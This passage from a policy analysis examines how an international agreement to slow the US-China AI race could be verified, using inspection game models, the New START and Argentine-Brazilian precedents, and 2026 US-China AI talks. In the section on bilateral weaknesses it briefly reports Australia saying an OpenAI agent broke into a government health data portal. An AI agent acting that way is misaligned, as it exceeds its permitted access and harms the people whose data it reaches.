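| Feature | How common it is |
|---|---|
| Any provision for settling disputes | About half of all agreements |
| Any provision for monitoring | Just over half of all agreements |
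| Formal role for an intergovernmental organisation in monitoring | 63% of disarmament agreements, under a quarter of other security agreements |
| Formal punishment provisions | Almost half of economic and human rights agreements, far fewer security and environmental ones |

The first two rows include much that isn't delegation. Settling disputes may mean friendly talks or compulsory adjudication, and monitoring may mean that states report on themselves. When agreements provide for punishment, they usually assign it to an existing organisation, and the average agreement doesn't create a new one.

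The 63% figure is the most encouraging for supporters of a third-party host, because disarmament is the closest of these fields to an agreement to slow the AI race. But a formal role in monitoring may be a small one. The sample also includes only agreements that states concluded, so it leaves out negotiations that failed over inspection, like the British case.

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, observe that governments often prefer vaguer rules and weaker delegation to precise, binding rules with a third party in charge. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, find that informal bodies appeal to states that want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. An AI agreement needs the speed and flexibility, but ambiguity and weak enforcement could ruin it. Governments might still set up a weak host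 because they prefer one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured their real equivalents. Their purpose is to show how exposure and detection interact. In each period, two rivals score as follows:

| What happens | Score |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each |
| Both race | 1 each |
| One cheats while the other holds back | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other |

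Each side values a point next period at 0.8 of a point now. If one side cheats, inspectors catch it with probability *q*. If they do, the agreement ends and both sides race from then on. If they don't, the other side never finds out and the agreement continues.

Suppose first that inspection exposes no secrets. Holding back for ever is worth 3 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.8² × 3 and so on, or 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Racing for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Each side therefore loses 10 points when the agreement ends, or 8 in today's terms if it ends next period. A side that cheats now scores 5 instead of 3, gaining 2 points, but loses 8 with probability *q*. It does at least as well by keeping the agreement if 8*q* is at least 2, which means *q* is at least 0.25.

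Now let inspection cost each side *c* points per period in exposed secrets. Closer inspection exposes more, so let *c* = *kq*, where a higher *k* means leakier inspectors. Keeping the agreement is now worth (3 − *kq*)/0.2 = 15 − 5*kq*, which is 10 − 5*kq* more than racing. Cheating still gains 2 points, because the inspectors come either way. The expected loss from cheating is 0.8*q*(10 − 5*kq*), or *q*(8 − 4*kq*). For restraint to hold, this must be at least 2, which gives:

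*q* ≥ 1/(4 − 2*kq*)

This assumes that *kq* is below 2, since above that the agreement is worth less than racing.

Closer inspection catches more cheats, but it also makes the agreement less valuable and so less worth keeping, which is why *q* appears on both sides of the inequality. Rearranging the inequality gives *q*(4 − 2*kq*) ≥ 1. The left side is greatest when *q* = 1/*k*, where it equals 2/*k*. If *k* is more than 2, this maximum is below 1, so no level of inspection can work.

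| Inspectors | *k* | Values of *q* that sustain restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly discreet | 0 | 0.25 to 1 |
| Third party | 1 | about 0.29 to 1 |
| Leaky third party | 1.8 | about 0.38 to 0.73 |
| Rival | 3 | none |

With *k* = 1, the condition becomes 2*q*² − 4*q* + 1 ≤ 0, whose lower root is 1 − √½, or about 0.29. The leaky third party can inspect too much as well as too little. If it catches more than 73% of cheats, it exposes so many secrets that the agreement is no longer worth keeping.

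In this example, the treaty is possible only with a third party, but that result depends on the values chosen for *k*. If rival inspectors had a *k* of 1.5, they could do the job themselves. A sceptic can accept the algebra and still deny that a third party would be so much more discreet than rival inspectors.

The example also favours agreements in general, because it assumes that cheating once can't win the race. Daley warns that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, their discovery provides information but comes too late to be a warning. If a successful cheat earned 12 points instead of 5, cheating would bring an immediate gain of 9 and a later loss of at most 8, so even inspectors who caught every cheat would deter nobody.

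False alarms also make cheating harder to deter. Suppose discreet inspectors wrongly accuse an honest party 5% of the time, and each accusation ends the agreement. The agreement's advantage over racing, *P*, is now 2 + 0.8 × 0.95 × *P*, so it falls from 10 to about 8.3. Cheating raises the chance of collapse from 0.05 to *q*, so restraint requires 0.8(*q* − 0.05) × 8.3 to be at least 2. The minimum *q* therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.35.

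In a real negotiation, governments would argue about how high *q* had to be. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

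### Will anyone act on the findings?

Inspectors deter cheating only if somebody acts on what they find. Suppose the parties act on a share *r* of a third party's findings and ignore the rest because they doubt them or find them inconvenient. The inspectors expose as many secrets as before, but a cheat now faces consequences with probability *rq* instead of *q*. The condition becomes *rq*(4 − 2*kq*) ≥ 1. If *k* is 1 or more, the left side can't exceed 2*r*/*k*, so *r* must be at least *k*/2.

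For the third party with *k* = 1, the parties must therefore act on at least half the findings. If they act on exactly half, the inspectors have to catch every cheat, but if they act on 80%, a *q* of about 0.39 is enough.

This shows a weakness in premise 4, which says that a third party would expose fewer secrets *or* be believed more. Improving one isn't enough if the other gets worse by the same proportion. A host that leaks a third as much as rival inspectors is no better than they are if the parties are only a third as likely to act on its findings.

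Some critics of arms control think *r* is low whoever does the inspecting. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) claims that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's breaches because it wants to protect the arms control process. If so, better inspectors would help less than their supporters hope. An impartial finding might still be harder to ignore than a secret intelligence report, because the other parties would know about it too.

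Governments might also act more readily if the penalty were less drastic than ending the agreement. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, so it may be a mistake to assume that one breach must end the agreement. But a milder penalty deters less. In the example, a cheat would lose about 3.9 points if the agreement were suspended for three periods, instead of 8 if it ended. With perfectly discreet inspectors, *q* would then have to be at least 0.51.

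This argument assumes that the body exists, and premise 5 has the least evidence behind it. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly monitors regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to anything similarly invasive. The rivals also cannot assume that a host will stay honest once they have built it. Kydd's work on mediators suggests that its staff may ignore a breach to save the agreement that pays them, which would lower *q* no matter how willing the parties were to act.

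The best reply is that the host doesn't have to be perfect. The third party in the example works even if it misses most cheats, as long as it is discreet and the parties act on what it finds. Governments can also limit their risk by keeping the right to leave, and Koremenos found that the average agreement has a withdrawal clause. These points make it reasonable to hope that premise 5 is true, but only the record of real inspection bodies can show how likely it is.

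### When more information makes a race worse

It helps to know whether a rival is keeping a promise, but knowing how strong the rival is can make a race more dangerous. The argument so far assumes that both kinds of knowledge help.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to apply, which slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the world is more likely to avoid disaster if that team has applied more safety. Having more teams, or more hostility between them, can increase the danger. Surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities, or even their own.

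A simple version with two labs shows how this happens. Each lab's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The winner's safety level, also between 0 and 1, is the chance that its AI turns out safe. Each lab values winning with a safe AI at 1 and any other outcome at 0.

| What the labs know | Winner's safety | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab's capability | 0.5 | 50% |
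| Only their own capability | Half its own capability, 1/3 on average | 67% |
| Both capabilities | Its lead over the loser, 1/3 on average | 67% |

If neither lab knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, because a little more safety would lower their chance of winning enough to cancel the benefit. A lab that knows only its own capability, *x*, and expects its rival to set safety at half the rival's capability, wins with probability 2(*x* − *s*) if it chooses safety *s*. Its score, 2*s*(*x* − *s*), is highest when *s* = *x*/2. The stronger lab wins, and since its capability averages 2/3, its safety averages 1/3. If both labs know both capabilities, the weaker one will drop its safety to zero if that could let it win. To win, the stronger lab must then keep its safety no higher than its lead, which also averages 1/3.

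Real labs already have a fair idea of their own capability, so a host that published every lab's capability would move them from the second row to the third. In this version the average risk stays the same, but close races become more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. For example, a leader with capability 0.9 applies safety of 0.45 when it doesn't know its rival's capability. It cuts its safety to 0.1 if it learns that the rival is at 0.8, and raises it to 0.7 if it learns that the rival is at 0.2.

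Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also find, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, that disclosure can raise or lower the risk, depending on the race. If American labs are closer to each other than Chinese labs are to them, publishing capabilities would be most dangerous among American labs. However, the two-lab version of the model assumes that each lab is free to choose its safety level, so an agreement that enforced a minimum level would remove much of the danger.

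These models also leave out war. Rendall and colleagues worry that two governments might each expect to win one. That is a reason to reveal more about capability, since a government that knew it was weaker might back down. But knowing who is ahead could also tempt the stronger side to attack, or make the weaker side race harder.

### Compliance or capability?

A host should report whether a party complied and keep what it learns about the party's capabilities confidential, unless the agreement requires otherwise. For a cap on compute, it could say that a training run stayed within the cap and how sure the inspectors are, without saying how close the run came to the cap. This requires what Daley calls "filterability", which means that monitors can separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party can check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He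 admits nobody knows whether this will work for frontier compute against a hostile state.

A pause triggered by a capability threshold reveals something about capability, because the host has to announce that a party has crossed the threshold. Leaving out the name wouldn't help in an agreement between two parties, because the one that hadn't crossed it would know that the other had. The host should therefore make the announcement when the pause takes effect and both sides have to stop. If it warned a month earlier that one party was getting close, the other would have a month to cut its safety work and catch up.

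## The case for leaving it to the two main rivals

For most of the half-century after 1972, Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear arsenals without a host organisation. Their own officials exchanged data, inspected each other's bases and argued about suspected breaches. A sceptic can fairly ask why the United States and China would need an outside body to do the same for AI.

### What two governments do better

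Two parties can change a rule faster than ten. Suppose each government has an 80% chance of accepting a new compute threshold within a month, whatever the others do. The chance that two governments both accept it in that time is 64%, but the chance that ten all accept it is only 11%. Speed matters if a limit may be useless after eighteen months. But this is a reason to have few members, and a host could serve two members as easily as ten. A host might be faster than direct talks if the members let it update technical rules by itself.

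The argument about leaks is stronger. A rival usually gains most from a state's secrets, which is why letting in its inspectors is so risky. But if Chinese labs are only months behind American ones, a Chinese inspector might see little in an American data centre that China would not soon work out anyway. An inspector from a country with no frontier lab could take home years of progress. Nuclear powers have a similar problem, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help non-nuclear states build a bomb, so they have to be careful about letting inspectors from those states look closely at a warhead. In a two-party agreement, the secrets reach only one foreign government, which has its own reasons not to pass them on.

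A government that does its own inspections also has nobody else to blame if they miss a breach. If a host does them instead, each government can say it trusted the host's experts, and the experts can say they lacked access. It is reasonable to guess that leaders who expect the blame themselves might pay for better inspections and read the results sooner.

The hardest argument to answer is that a host organisation couldn't enforce an agreement, because it has no army and no chips. If China broke a cap on compute, it would have to fear that the United States would resume training, tighten its chip controls or do something worse. The host could only report the breach to the government that had to respond. Governments probably act most readily on evidence that their own people gathered, and in the earlier worked example, a treaty failed if the parties ignored too many of the inspectors' findings.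 If the two rivals inspected each other, their greater readiness to act on the findings could therefore partly make up for the secrets their inspectors would learn.

### How Americans and Russians checked each other

The first nuclear agreements, in 1972, relied on national technical means, which are a state's own methods of watching others, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and a joint commission met to discuss anything suspicious. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles added on-site inspection. New START, which took effect in February 2011, combined all these methods. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

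Twice a year each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with the location of each and an identifying number for each missile and bomber. Between lists, it sent a notice whenever a weapon moved to another base or changed status. The two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 of these notices by early 2023. Each side could use satellites to check whether the other's bases matched the lists.

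Each side could also make 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learned the number without seeing the design.

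Inspectors could check only ten missiles a year, but they chose which ones. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner declared, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of them, rising to 88% after a second year. If only one missile in 400 was overloaded, the chance in the first year would be about 2.5%. The negotiators could accept that because a few extra warheads hardly affect the nuclear balance. But one hidden AI training run could decide the race, so a quota that catches only widespread cheating might not be enough.

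A Bilateral Consultative Commission dealt with disputes. Its members met in private and could adjust the inspection procedures without asking their legislatures to ratify the treaty again. They had no neutral chairman and no casting vote, so a dispute stayed open until the two delegations agreed. From 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had made some bombers and submarine launch tubes unable to carry nuclear weapons. The complaint was still unresolved when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty five years later.

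Inspections had stopped even earlier, in March 2020, when both sides paused them because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, saying that sanctions and visa rules kept its inspectors from reaching American bases on equal terms, and then postponed a meeting of the commission. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, mainly because of Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notices.

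What happened next gives some support to the case for bilateral verification. The US State Department concluded that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2023, but had not exceeded it on a large scale. The limits therefore roughly held without inspectors, probably because each side still had satellites and could have added warheads if the other did. However, the department also said it could no longer confirm that Russia was complying. Losing inspectors would be a bigger problem for AI, because satellites can detect a data centre but not what its chips are computing.

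The United States and Russia used New START's only permitted extension in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. In November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met for more than an hour and discussed nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Their joint declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but no new limits.

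### Great powers and outside inspectors

Emery-Xu and colleagues say that great powers have not accepted inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and this is mostly true. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have all let the IAEA into some civilian sites, but they choose which ones, and they exclude their weapons.

Chemical weapons are a partial exception. The United States and Russia both let inspectors from an international organisation watch them destroy their declared stockpiles, which the United States finished doing in 2023. However, both had already decided they could do without those weapons. It is much easier for a country to let outsiders watch it destroy something it doesn't want than to let them into the buildings where it does its most valuable work.

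Power probably explains the pattern. Regional powers accept inspectors partly because stronger states insist on it and offer civilian nuclear technology in return. Hardly any state can put that kind of pressure on the United States or China, except the other. An outside inspectorate for AI would therefore need each of them to demand it as a condition of its own restraint. This has not happened before with a technology that both wanted to keep, so a planner should not count on it.

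This record gives the bilateral case less support than it first appears to, however, because only the United States has let a rival's inspectors count its nuclear warheads. China has never accepted another state's inspectors at its nuclear bases, and it still declines to negotiate limits on its arsenal with the United States and Russia. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way nuclear negotiations "neither fair nor realistic" at this stage, because China has so many fewer weapons. China has admitted international inspectors to some civilian nuclear sites and chemical plants, so its officials have more experience with outside inspectors than with a rival's, though Americans may find a rival's more familiar.

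### A joint inspectorate with an outside check

Argentina and Brazil found something in between. In the 1980s each revealed that it had built a uranium-enrichment plant that no international inspector had visited. Their presidents began to tour each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two governments set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It keeps a common record of nuclear material in both countries and sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. Most of the inspectors work for their own country's nuclear bodies, but during an inspection they answer to ABACC. The secretary, who runs the agency, comes from each country in turn.

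Later in 1991, Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a second agreement. The IAEA inspects the same plants, often together with ABACC and sometimes with shared equipment, but it reaches its own conclusions. Each inspectorate makes up for a weakness in the other. An Argentine inspector has a strong incentive to notice a Brazilian breach, and the IAEA can reassure other states that the two neighbours haven't agreed to overlook each other's breaches.

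An American-Chinese version would send Chinese inspectors to data centres in Virginia and American inspectors to data centres in Guizhou, under one set of rules and with a shared archive. A small outside team could check their work. The two governments would keep control, and other countries would have more than the rivals' word to rely on. The main drawback is that the rivals would still see each other's secrets.

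ABACC is only a modest precedent for this. Argentina and Brazil had already stopped treating each other as military threats when they created it, neither had a bomb, and the agency has yet to handle a serious breach. It shows that former rivals can run a joint inspectorate for more than thirty years, but it is less clear whether current rivals could start one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

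The United States and China have talked about AI before, and the talks lapsed. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, trace the official talks to November 2023, when the two governments recognised the need for them. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, the delegations were mismatched because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, says the two countries held no official AI dialogue for more than two years after Geneva, during some of the fastest progress in the field's history.

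President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported talks between the two teams just before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. The visit produced a dialogue and an incident channel, and each government published its own account:

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
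| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The American wording comes from the fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese version from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two versions agree on the substance. The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording". This difference in wording does little harm by itself, but both sides would need to mean the same thing by "super intelligence" in a treaty that limited it.

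Neither account limits what anybody may build, and it isn't clear that either side has a duty to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Without the first step, even an honest government could have nothing to report because its companies hadn't told it about an incident.

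US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue.

### Shenzhen and the missing guardrails

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Reports differ on what they agreed about AI:

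- **"Minimum guardrails".** BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) said that the leaders had agreed to establish these.
- **"Joint guardrails".** This was Trump's own phrase in Washington the next day. He said that the two of them were "going to do" some, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.
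- **Human involvement in military decisions.** Bessent said that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.
- **No specific mechanism.** Global Times (2026), relaying China's official news agency, has Xi calling for closer coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain always under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account also has Trump calling for cooperation, but it describes no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

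The safest reading is that the leaders agreed on the principle of human control, and that Trump announced he intended to negotiate something more. The claim that they settled on "minimum guardrails" goes further than Trump's own words and has no support in the Chinese account. The principle may still be worth having, but it would be very hard to verify, because an officer who takes two seconds to approve a machine's plan still counts as involved.

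Whether the promised November exchange took place depends on what the governments meant by it, whereas an inspectorate would at least have had to publish a date. Yonhap thought they probably meant the leaders' meeting itself. If so, the exchange happened, but in a meeting of about an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan and oil. If the governments meant a working session of officials, the accounts from Shenzhen do not describe one.

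Trump also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. This helps the practical case for a bilateral deal, because this administration would reject a host with worldwide membership and the power to make rules. His objection doesn't rule out a small technical body that serves two governments and makes no rules. China's foreign ministry, by contrast, wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, though it also called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports.

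The race continued during the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent remotely. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. According to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the new rule took effect on the day the leaders met.

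The day after the summit, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins." A president who believes that has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement would need a reliable way to detect cheating and a penalty for it, and the bilateral track so far has neither.

### Where the bilateral case is weak

When an agreement has only two parties, nobody else is there to settle their disagreements about facts. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the 1987 INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it and accused the United States of its own breaches. Their joint commission met but resolved nothing, and the United States withdrew in 2019. America's NATO allies endorsed the accusation only in December 2018, nearly five years after it became public, and a dispute over an AI agreement might need to be settled sooner than that.

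An outsider might have had little effect on Russia, which could have refused to let anyone measure the missile or kept its policy despite a finding against it. Allies would have benefited, because they could have decided whether to back a penalty without relying on the accuser's word.

Any quarrel between the two governments can also disrupt bilateral inspection. The war in Ukraine ended warhead inspections even though it had nothing to do with them. The AI relationship looks at least as fragile. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and American politics to test it. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

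A host wouldn't be immune to this, since an angry government can expel the host's inspectors too. But the host's staff, records and equipment would survive the quarrel, and the two sides could resume without rebuilding everything. A host also has members or staff who want the work to continue, which helps as long as they don't overlook breaches to protect the agreement.

A deal between the United States and China would not bind other countries, and this matters more than Trump's description of the two as the only leading players suggests. American officials evidently worry about computing power elsewhere, since they have restricted what Chinese companies can rent overseas. If a cap covered only American and Chinese territory, a developer in either country might move its largest training run to a friendly third country. Incidents also cross borders. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had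 broken into a government health data portal there, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have alerted the Australian government.

The two rivals could jointly put pressure on other countries, as they have done over nuclear weapons. But those countries might reasonably suspect that the rivals wanted to stay ahead of everyone else, and would ask for more than the rivals' word that they were restraining themselves.

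### When bilateral verification is the better choice

These strengths and weaknesses suggest that the two governments should do the work themselves when most of the following conditions hold:

1. **No third country can upset the bargain.** Either nobody else has the chips and the skills to build what the agreement restricts, or the two rivals control the supply.
2. **Each side can check most of the bargain from outside.** Satellites and intelligence would then limit the damage if inspections stopped.
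3. **Small breaches matter little.** A limited quota of inspections can catch cheating on a large scale before it changes the balance.
4. **Inspectors learn little that their own government could use.** Otherwise one side may prefer no agreement to an agreement that exposes it.
5. **Each side can answer a breach by itself.** It then has no need to convince allies or chip suppliers before it acts.

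New START met these conditions fairly well. Two countries held most of the world's nuclear weapons, satellites could watch the silos, a few hidden warheads made little difference, and covers hid the warheads' designs. A cap on training compute meets the first condition only while advanced chips remain scarce, and probably fails the third. The incident channel is a much better candidate for a two-party agreement, because warnings need to arrive quickly and nobody has to judge compliance. A Chinese scholar quoted by aisafetychina calls a sweeping American-Chinese framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow steps like this one, along with technical exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises. The two governments could take these steps before agreeing on a third party, and the steps would still be useful if they brought one in later.

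## Which functions to hand over and which to keep

An agreement to slow the AI race involves at least eleven functions: convening meetings, setting and updating thresholds, registering chips and training runs, receiving incident reports, inspecting, stating facts, judging compliance, settling disputes, imposing penalties, sharing benefits and developing AI jointly. A government would lose almost nothing by handing over some of these, but handing over others would let foreigners decide how fast its most valuable industry may grow. The United States and China could let a host organisation keep a register of chips while they do the inspections themselves, or let it inspect while they decide between themselves what counts as a breach.

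Maas and Villalobos, in *International AI Institutions*, collect 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sort them into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies, doing joint research and sharing out benefits. They find that most proposals are vague about the features a new body would need. In 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues described four bodies that would perform most of these functions: a Commission on Frontier AI to establish the science, an Advanced AI Governance Organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor them, a Frontier AI Collaborative to spread access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project to do research. Bremmer and Suleyman come closest to an impartial host, imagining American-Chinese guardrails "proposed and policed by a third party".

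Two proposals are detailed enough to compare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting shared safety standards.

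### Meetings, warnings and registers

Convening meetings is the easiest function to hand over. If a host sends the invitations and keeps the minutes, neither government has to make the first move after a quarrel. The governments lose only some control over scheduling, and both already attend many meetings that other organisations arrange.

Incident reports are slightly harder to hand over. A host could warn countries that the channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out, and it might notice that five minor reports from five countries describe the same fault. Maas and Villalobos say that Mulgan and others have proposed a standard global database for such reports. But a government that reports an incident risks embarrassment, and its report may reveal a weakness to attackers before anyone has fixed it. Urgent warnings should therefore go straight to the rival, with a copy to the host,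 which can release the details later. Both rivals could probably accept this arrangement. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident similarly requires a state to warn the countries that an accident may affect, either directly or through the IAEA.

A register of chips is more useful if one body keeps all of it. Suppose a factory in Taiwan ships 10,000 chips to Singapore, but only 9,000 of them appear in Singapore's declaration. Neither the factory's records nor the declaration looks suspicious by itself, but a registrar who holds both will ask about the missing 1,000.

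A full register has a drawback, because it would also show where each country's computing power is. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each member would have 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. (Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Each member would also update its list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The treaty's technical body would then pass everything unfiltered to the American and Chinese governments. That would give up discretion, a third party's main advantage over rival inspectors. Scher and colleagues believe that both governments will insist on doing their own analysis, and they may be right. But a host could start by giving each side only the totals and any discrepancies.

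The rivals could plausibly agree to register new chips, because very few companies can make advanced ones. Older chips would be harder to trace, and the rivals would find it harder to discuss chips used by their militaries.

Training runs are even more sensitive. Under the draft treaty, a developer planning any run above 10²² operations would first have to show the technical body all its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A notice giving only the run's size, place and date would reveal much less, and is probably the most either rival would accept at first.

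Instead of starting with these light functions and adding others as trust grows, the drafters of an AI agreement could write the heavier functions into the first text and specify what would bring them into force. The IAEA developed in roughly the gradual way, but it took 40 years to get from its foundation in 1957 to the stronger inspection powers of 1997, and an AI agreement might not have that long.

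### Who moves the threshold

The rivals have to agree the first threshold themselves, because it settles how much each of them gives up. Updating it is more technical. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If this continued, a developer who obeyed a cap of 10²⁴ operations could, after two years, build a model that would have taken nine times as much compute when the treaty began. To keep the cap equally strict, somebody would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10²³. The draft treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient, to slow this erosion, but such research is much harder to police than data centres.

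If a host updates the thresholds to save time, each government loses some control over its own developers, and a lower cap may hurt one side more than the other. As a compromise, the draft treaty lets the Director-General of the technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto.

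This is quick, but it favours whichever side wants the looser limit, since that side only has to refuse. The governments could instead let the host tighten the cap by up to a factor of three each year unless both objected. Each would then know in advance the most it could lose. Some evidence suggests they might agree to something like this. Von Ingersleben, whom Maas and Villalobos cite, found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, although their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. But ordinary technical standards don't decide who wins a race, so this is only weak evidence.

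### Finding facts and judging them

Inspection requires governments to reveal more secrets than most other functions do, so a discreet third party can add the most there. Rival governments will accept inspection only if inspectors see little beyond what they need.

After the visit, someone has to report the facts. Allies will find a third party's account more convincing than the accuser's, but by using one, governments lose the option of keeping a breach quiet. They sometimes want that option even when the breach is their rival's, because a private complaint may get results that a public one would not. A host could therefore give the parties the report a few days before anyone else sees it.

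Judging compliance is a separate task because it requires weighing the harm from each kind of mistake. Suppose inspectors conclude there is a 60% chance that a data centre trained a model above the cap. Whether the parties should act depends on what action they would take. Let *p* be the chance that there was a breach, *X* the harm from acting against an innocent party, and *Y* the harm from ignoring a guilty one. The average harm is (1 − *p*)*X* from acting and *pY* from doing nothing, so it is better to act when *p* is above *X*/(*X* + *Y*).

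A needless second visit does little harm. If ignoring a breach would be four times as bad as a needless visit, the parties should order the visit whenever *p* is above 0.2. Wrongful sanctions could do far more damage. If they would be four times as bad as ignoring a breach, the parties should impose sanctions only when *p* is above 0.8. When *p* is 0.6, the parties should order another visit but not impose sanctions. If the inspector had to write either "breach" or "no breach", she would have to choose one standard of proof for both decisions.

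Separating inspection from enforcement also protects the inspector. If her report automatically triggered sanctions, both governments would lobby her, and she might write something vague. She can be franker if somebody else decides how to respond to her findings.

The judges may suppress the facts, particularly if the accused has friends among them. To prevent this, the inspectors should send their report to every party before the judges meet. A government that disagrees with the judges can still act on the report.

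Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept an outside judge on the large questions. China rejected an international tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea in 2016. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear new cases. An outside panel could still give an opinion on whether a government had breached the agreement, and that government would find a published opinion awkward to ignore.

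Binding rulings are more promising for narrow disputes. For example, the parties may disagree about how to count operations that a chip performs at low precision. The draft treaty would count them in two ways and use the higher number. A binding ruling would settle such a question in days, and the loser would give up little. Gutierrez has proposed an arbitration board that would hear complaints from AI developers as well as states, which makes sense because a mistaken finding might stop a company's work for months.

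### Why states keep the penalties

A host could suspend a member's vote or stop giving it technical help. But the penalties that would worry a great power rely on things that states control, such as markets, chips, visas and armed forces. To hand these penalties over to the host, a government would have to promise to cut off its own companies' trade, or take harsher action, whenever an international official told it to.

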